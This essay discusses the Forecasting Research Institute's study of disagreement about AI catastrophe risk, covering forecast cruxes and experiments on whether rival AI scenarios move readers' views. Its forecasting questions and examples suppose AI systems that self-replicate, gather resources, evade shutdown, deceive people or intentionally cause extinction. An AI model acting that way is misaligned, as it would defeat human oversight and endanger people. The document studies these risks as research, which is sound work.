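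A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The researchers also judged for themselves how well the lists matched, which is a weaker check than Caplan's ideological Turing test.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. But after eight weeks the concerned group's median was still more than a hundred times the skeptics', and ignorance of the arguments is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

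### The best shared crux

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

The strongest shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild."

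FRI calculated how much the answer would reduce disagreement for each of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. The median pair were a skeptic with the alias Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap between them would grow from about 23 points to 30. If it is no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19. A compromise between their forecasts gives a yes a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

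0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points.

That is only about one point less than before. By FRI's measure, the value of discrimination, the question would remove about 5% of their disagreement.

This crux works mainly by reassuring the concerned participants if nothing alarming turns up, rather than by moving both sides to a middle figure. The median skeptic would become ten times as worried after a yes, but gives a yes only a 1% chance.

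People also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Gus, a skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5%, because a yes would suggest that developers were building systems that are hard to control. Ume, one of the most worried participants, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to test a dangerous system this openly, and thought that a system that showed such abilities would most likely be aligned.

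### Why each side wanted different evidence

The table gives the median forecasts for six of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
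| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

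The skeptics doubted that anything could kill everyone by 2100, and they doubted that AI systems would try to gain power. They would therefore learn something from news of deadlier technologies, or of an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative. The concerned participants already thought that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, but were less sure whether anyone could control it. Most of their best questions were about alignment.

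For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. This is reasonable, because people whose judgment you trust have probably changed their minds for a good reason. But the trust didn't extend to the other side. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their forecasts if those researchers became much less worried. Both groups expect the researchers to stay about as worried as they are, which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave most skeptics' forecasts unchanged. By FRI's measure, the answer would probably widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Such questions show whom each side trusts, but not what evidence would change those people's minds.

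Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

A question about much faster growth, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, looked more promising. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who argue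 about whether AI will cause explosive growth should spend more time on what such growth would imply.

### What the evidence shows so far

Most of the questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, so they can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The question about mathematics has almost certainly resolved yes. It covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's famous list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026, is on both lists. Williams reports that AI had already produced a computer-checked proof of another Millennium Prize problem, so the answer doesn't depend on the Riemann proof alone. Under the rules, a panel must confirm that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

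The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, but neither group expected to learn much from it. The answer's information value was zero for the median skeptic and 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. If the answer was yes, the median forecast of catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics, so most of the gap would remain. If the participants were right about what would change their minds, this remarkable AI achievement does little to settle the argument.

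The METR question is still open. No evaluator appears to have announced a finding that covers all three abilities, and if one does, people may argue about whether it counts. A reader commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found some of the wording confusing and pointed out that leading models run on specialized hardware, which could make one of the requirements much harder to meet than the rest. Answering the questions about what superforecasters and alignment researchers think will require new surveys.

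Neither camp did well on the 2022 tournament's short-run forecasts. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that level in 2025, which Longterm Wiki reports the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI later achieved. Longterm Wiki reports that the experts were 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. If that is the ratio of the two groups' probabilities, the experts still gave those results only about a 24% chance.

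These results are a reason to rely less on superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is moving. They are weaker evidence about who is right about catastrophe. FRI recruited the concerned participants of 2023 separately from the experts, so they can't be credited with the experts' better record. Some skeptics did argue that AI would take longer than experts think, but much of their case was about whether AI would want to kill everyone and could manage it, and winning a mathematics medal doesn't show either. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's being right about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

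### The same danger on different timetables

The groups' expectations for the more distant future were surprisingly close in some ways. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group.

They also gave similar chances to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a world in which the typical person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

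| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected most of the danger within a lifetime, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over centuries. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said this would never happen.

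The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI had mastered most cognitive work. Many important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and AI would need better physical abilities to take control of resources. Societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

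The agreement over a thousand years is easy to overstate, because asking about many outcomes over a long period can hide large differences about each one. For example, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast even a century ahead. But the answers show that these skeptics didn't think AI was safe. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

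### Two chains of events

The remaining explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that reality seldom follows a theory. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. They often started by observing that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

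A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure." Suppose two people each list four things that must all happen, and give each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is about 6%. The risk of extinction is then about 6% if the list is of things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 94% if it is of things that must go right for humanity to survive. The result depends on which outcome each person expects if nothing special happens.

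Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement doubted that this was a general difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long arguments about other subjects. If they don't, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to build a longer argument, whatever kind of reasoning they prefer. A third replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

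That objection is weaker than it was in 2024, since those records come mainly from geopolitical questions about the next two years, and the superforecasters' forecasts about AI have since been badly wrong. But the concerned participants didn't persuade the superforecasters, and even if they were right about the speed of AI, later steps of their argument could still be wrong.

### Why the best crux was so weak

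Poor questions are part of the reason. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But two of the questions about this were worth nothing to the median person in either group, and one participant complained that forecasting one of them was "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who judged the result. Answers also changed when people had more time. For a question about two increasingly deadly AI disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes fell from 37% in the ten-minute version to 17% in the one-hour version, which was below their starting estimate.

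The participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group expected to learn little from the adoption of several proposed AI policies, but some of its members lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

With only 11 people in each group, chance affected the results too. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, a few of the top questions stayed near the top, but much of the ranking below them was noise. FRI also picked people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most. Someone who put the risk at 3% might have found different questions useful.

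Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the size of the disagreement may itself be the reason. They argue that if one question could resolve most of it, the two sides would already disagree less. One question could still account for the entire disagreement, but only if the two sides agreed about what some event would mean for the risk and disagreed sharply about whether it would happen in the next few years. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% agree that an event by 2030 would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that without it there would be almost no chance. The skeptic must then give the event a 0.2% chance and the concerned person a 50% chance.

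FRI's participants found no question that met both conditions. They disagreed sharply about explosive growth, but their views on what it would imply did not divide along group lines. A finding by METR would move them by very different amounts, or even in opposite directions. The search at the CSET workshop two years later, with different people, also failed, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Better wording might have produced a crux worth two or three times as much, but it probably would not have closed most of the gap, because the groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI becomes dangerous and what to assume without direct evidence.

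Several weaker cruxes could still add up. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, they would together remove about 40%. The actual total would probably be lower, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to do other things on the list. FRI didn't ask for forecasts on combinations of events, so nobody can calculate the real figure.

### Arguments without scenarios

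The participants exchanged arguments and forecasts, not full scenarios, so the project can't show whether writing competing scenarios would have worked better. Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much different "stories" of AI going well or badly matter within each group.

The participants' comments suggest that stories might have helped, but that some people would have distrusted them. Yael, who was concerned about AI risk, thought one of the skeptics' best arguments was the lack of a very concrete story about everybody dying. Pascal, who was also concerned, listed the argument that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for estimating its probability. Blake complained that the other side found it far easier to imagine catastrophes than benign futures.

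A follow-up could test whether scenarios help by randomly splitting pairs of opponents into two equal groups. One group would search for cruxes as FRI's participants did. In the other, each person would use some of that time to write a page about the world they imagine if a question such as the one about METR resolved yes. Ume might describe an aligned system showing what it can do, and Gus a system that its developers are struggling to control. They could then replace the METR question with one about whether a system had resisted a real attempt to shut it down. Forecasters who had not taken part would judge both groups' questions, and scenarios would be worth the effort if the pairs who wrote them found clearly better cruxes.

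## Publishing rival narratives: do readers moderate or polarize?

The trained forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment argued for eight weeks and barely changed their minds. Most readers of two rival AI scenarios will spend at most an hour on them, and nobody will pay them to consider the other side. Reading both might make them less sure of their own view, or they might find support for it in each scenario.

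One possible bad result is backlash, in which a person reads an argument and moves away from its conclusion. Another is polarization, in which opposed groups end up further apart after seeing the same material. Polarization can happen without backlash. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 40%. If both read a frightening story and move to 6% and 50%, both have moved toward its conclusion, but the gap between them has grown from 35 to 44 percentage points.

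### Reported change and measured change

The belief that mixed evidence polarizes people comes largely from an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. They gave two invented studies to 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other the opposite. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing. The students rated how much their views had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

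But people are bad at reporting how their views have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that respondents often state their position instead. Before a 2017 Senate election in Alabama, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. 29% said "more likely," and many probably meant that they supported him anyway. If a researcher asks whether *AI 2027* made people more worried, some may likewise say yes because they were worried already.

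Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death penalty experiment with comparison groups. The 118 people who read the mixed pair of studies reported even larger changes than the Stanford students had, 2.6 points in favor among supporters and 3.1 points against among opponents. But Guess and Coppock also asked people for their actual opinions on a seven-point scale. Compared with participants who had read two inconclusive studies, supporters who read the mixed pair believed in deterrence 0.28 points more and opponents 0.30 points more, though only the second difference was statistically significant. Both camps seem to have moved in the same direction by about the same amount, although they reported moving apart.

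Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed polarization when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concludes that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently. Some apparent polarization is just neutral people forming a moderate opinion. That could easily happen to readers new to the argument about AI, and it would be no reason to withhold the scenarios from them.

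The death penalty study was one of three by Guess and Coppock. In another, 2,122 Americans saw evidence for or against gun control soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. The third used videos about the minimum wage. Of 24 estimated effects on people with different starting opinions, 23 went in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. These are averages, so a few individuals may have moved the other way. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, changes several participant counts but none of the conclusions.

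The minimum wage experiment, which had 1,169 participants, most closely resembles publishing rival accounts. Some participants watched one video for a higher minimum wage and one against, while others watched neutral videos about state wage laws. Those who watched the opposing videos named a figure about 50 to 60 cents higher than similar people who watched the neutral ones, whether they had previously favored a high minimum wage or a low one.

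However, one of the four combinations of presenters left opinions more spread out. The standard deviation of the wage people wanted was $4.28 after this pair, compared with $2.77 after the neutral videos and between $2.94 and $3.32 after the other three pairs. Guess and Coppock point out that this doesn't prove backlash, since some people may have moved further than others in the same direction. But it suggests that even a balanced pair can divide an audience, perhaps depending on who presents it.

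### Opposing views over weeks and months

The best-known evidence for backlash outside the laboratory comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a study that measured people's opinions directly. In 2017, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated Twitter account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans in the control group. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

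The estimated effect was 0.60 points among Republicans who correctly answered every question about the messages, but only 53 did. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The Republicans may have reacted against opposing views, or seeing more political messages of any kind may have had the same effect. They may also have disliked hearing from prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters.

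Later field experiments have mostly been more reassuring. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes one in which seeing news from the other side on Facebook for two months reduced hostility between political camps. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, during the 2020 American election, researchers cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found little backlash even against very one-sided news.

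A pair of scenarios differs from all of these because it gives readers two developed accounts at once, usually without insults. Bail and colleagues note that face-to-face contact between opposing groups has often led to compromise and understanding. Deliberative polling tries to use this effect. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in moderated groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Rival scenarios could serve as the briefing materials, and comparing the two surveys would measure changes in opinion without relying on participants to report them. The organizers would still need a control group to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the week's news.

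### What a story adds

Stories may persuade differently from arguments. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a story can make an imagined event resemble direct experience and leave readers less inclined to argue with its message. Psychologists call immersion in a story "narrative transportation." A reader anxious to find out how the committee in *AI 2027* will vote is probably not checking whether 300,000 copies of Agent-4 could speed up research fiftyfold.

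If this is right, a story has an advantage over an essay. Readers absorbed in the plot of *AI 2027* may raise fewer objections than readers of *AI as Normal Technology*. A skeptic's essay could therefore persuade fewer people than a scenario of rapid AI progress, even if the essay were better reasoned.

Stories can also improve how people regard those who disagree with them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn 2,480 comments about a disputed school rezoning plan into 124 first-person stories. In a separate experiment, people responded with more respect and trust to stories that were mostly about experiences than to stories that were mostly opinions, but the stories did not change their positions on diversity in education. Greater respect would still be useful for rival AI scenarios,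 since opponents who respect each other are more likely to look for a crux together.

### Arguments about AI risk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

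About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up just one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

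Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Before the event, people's estimates had not depended on how much they knew, but afterward those who knew less gave higher ones. The share of the audience who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%.

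The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two speakers also wrote the study. The survey was anonymous, but some attendees may still have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk. Although the conversation covered both sides, only one speaker had come to defend a position, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when two committed opponents each get a full hearing.

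In four informal polls, the order of the argument and its rebuttals may have mattered more than the argument itself. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the polls, which included about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the risk from AI before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

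One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute a lot to making music, was a decoy. People found it the third most compelling. AI Impacts also describes a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. These results are only suggestive, because the first poll was small and the pollsters did not randomize who saw counterarguments. But if the public can't tell a relevant argument from a decoy, small shifts in opinion after reading a scenario may be weak evidence of its quality.

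Experts' views seem harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The others were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. On average, the experts became slightly but not significantly more concerned, and *Situational Awareness* had much the same effect as the WIRED article. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

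Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Some may also have disliked being told a story. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one complained that it had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Dates don't seem to change public opinion much either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The dates hardly affected support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed more credible.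 However, UC Merced also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. An author who moves a scenario from 2035 to 2027 to create urgency may therefore gain nothing and lose some readers' trust.

### Stories about possible futures

A frightening story can make cooperation seem more likely. In a small pilot, 42 people from an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation on AI between the United States and China within 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president in a scenario where China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself and China planned to give it control of the military. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an attack, and 38% of this group said they would order it.

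The same group also rated all four kinds of cooperation as more likely. For example, they gave a 19% chance that the two countries would pause AI development, compared with 13% in the other group. They may have thought that such a crisis would scare governments into an agreement. The overall difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with about 21 people in each group it could easily be a fluke.

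Larger experiments have tested stories about other dangers. The As-If Machine is an AI system that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested it in two trials, one with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and one with 894 on cyberattacks against satellites. In the first trial, for instance, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

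The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 would put the average participant ahead of about 69% of the comparison group.

| Effect of writing about one's own life | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
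| Policy attitudes, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Participants felt that both risks were much closer, but their policy attitudes changed substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think many people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The two trials also measured attitudes with different questions, so their results are harder to compare. In both trials, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at the Harvard talk.

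Immersion in the story doesn't seem to explain the change in attitudes. How relevant the danger felt to participants' own lives accounted for most of the effect that the researchers could trace. But they measured relevance and attitudes at the same time, so they can't be sure which caused which.

Specific details helped some participants and put off others. The 14-month wait was among both the most commonly praised and the most commonly criticized details. Some people who wrote about science funding became so absorbed in their own medical problems that they lost sight of the policy. Readers of an AI scenario could similarly remember how a character lost a job but not what the government could have done about it.

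The experiment closest to a test of paired scenarios is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two accounts of 2050, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it does little. Some parents read both accounts as a neutral report. Others read them as AI-written letters, either from a stranger in 2050 or from their own child as an adult.

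The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points when the writer was a stranger and 0.54 when it was their child. But they had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to charity. The letters also made the bad future seem worse and the good future seem better, while lowering the good future's perceived likelihood by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this last analysis in advance, but it should worry anyone who pairs a hopeful AI scenario with a disaster, because the hopeful one may become more attractive but less believable.

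The study's main analysis left out nearly a third of the parents who passed the quality checks, because they did not read both futures. That left 659 people in the report group but only 480 in the group that received letters from their own child. If the parents who gave up on the letters differed from those who gave up on the report, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Every group also received two futures, so the experiment can't show publishers whether reading two works better than reading one.

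### The missing trial

No trial appears to have given readers two full, rival AI scenarios and measured the effect on their views. The existing AI studies used talks, short arguments, excerpts or a single scenario, and the large trials of stories covered other subjects. So nobody knows whether reading *AI 2027* alongside an equally vivid account of gradual change would bring readers' views closer together.

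A suitable trial would randomly assign people to read the fast account, the gradual account, both or neither. Everyone would give probabilities for the same few events before reading, immediately afterward and a month later. The researchers would then check whether the gap between people who started out worried and those who didn't had grown or shrunk. They should also ask readers which question's answer would most change their minds, because a pair of scenarios could help people see where they disagree without changing any of their probabilities.

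Such a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the worried and unworried camps are equally large, detecting a difference of the same size between their shifts would take about four times as many people. Asking for opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers, since researchers could then allow for where each person started.

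### How to publish a pair

Until someone runs that trial, most advice on publishing rival scenarios has to be inferred from these neighboring studies.

Publishers should assume that many people will read only one account. The climate experiment supports this fairly directly, since many participants skipped one or both futures even though they had signed up for a study. Publishers could put a one-page comparison first, listing the main branch points and what each side expects for the same dates.

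Nobody seems to have tested which scenario should come first. The AI Impacts polls suggest that what follows an argument can reverse its effect, but the counterarguments may have worked regardless of where they appeared. A website could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which account each visitor sees first. In print, the two accounts could alternate, with both entries for a given date, such as December 2028, on facing pages. If one side gets a reply to the other, the other side should get one of the same length.

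The two accounts should be equally vivid. This is also an inference, from evidence that vivid stories can make risks feel closer and strengthen people's feelings about contrasting futures. If the fast account follows an engineer who discovers that an AI has been deceiving her, the gradual one could follow a claims adjuster in Ohio who still has to sign every decision, rather than present statistics about adoption. Each story should also explain which policy or event caused what happens to its character, and cite a source for any detail that readers are likely to doubt.

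Publishers need to be careful how they present each scenario's probability. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, "e.g. 5%," did worst at raising people's estimates. A commenter suggested that people who had started higher moved down toward that figure. If so, a single number beside a scenario may also pull readers' estimates toward it. A publisher could ask readers for their own estimate first and then show both authors' numbers together, with a reminder that neither story covers every possibility. No study here has tested this arrangement.

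To learn how a pair of scenarios affects readers, publishers should ask for a probability estimate before and after reading, rather than asking "Did this change your mind?" If the website randomizes the order, they can also compare people who saw the fast scenario first with people who saw the gradual one first. If the two groups finish with very different estimates, the order is influencing them, and the publisher should change the layout before drawing conclusions about which scenario is more convincing.
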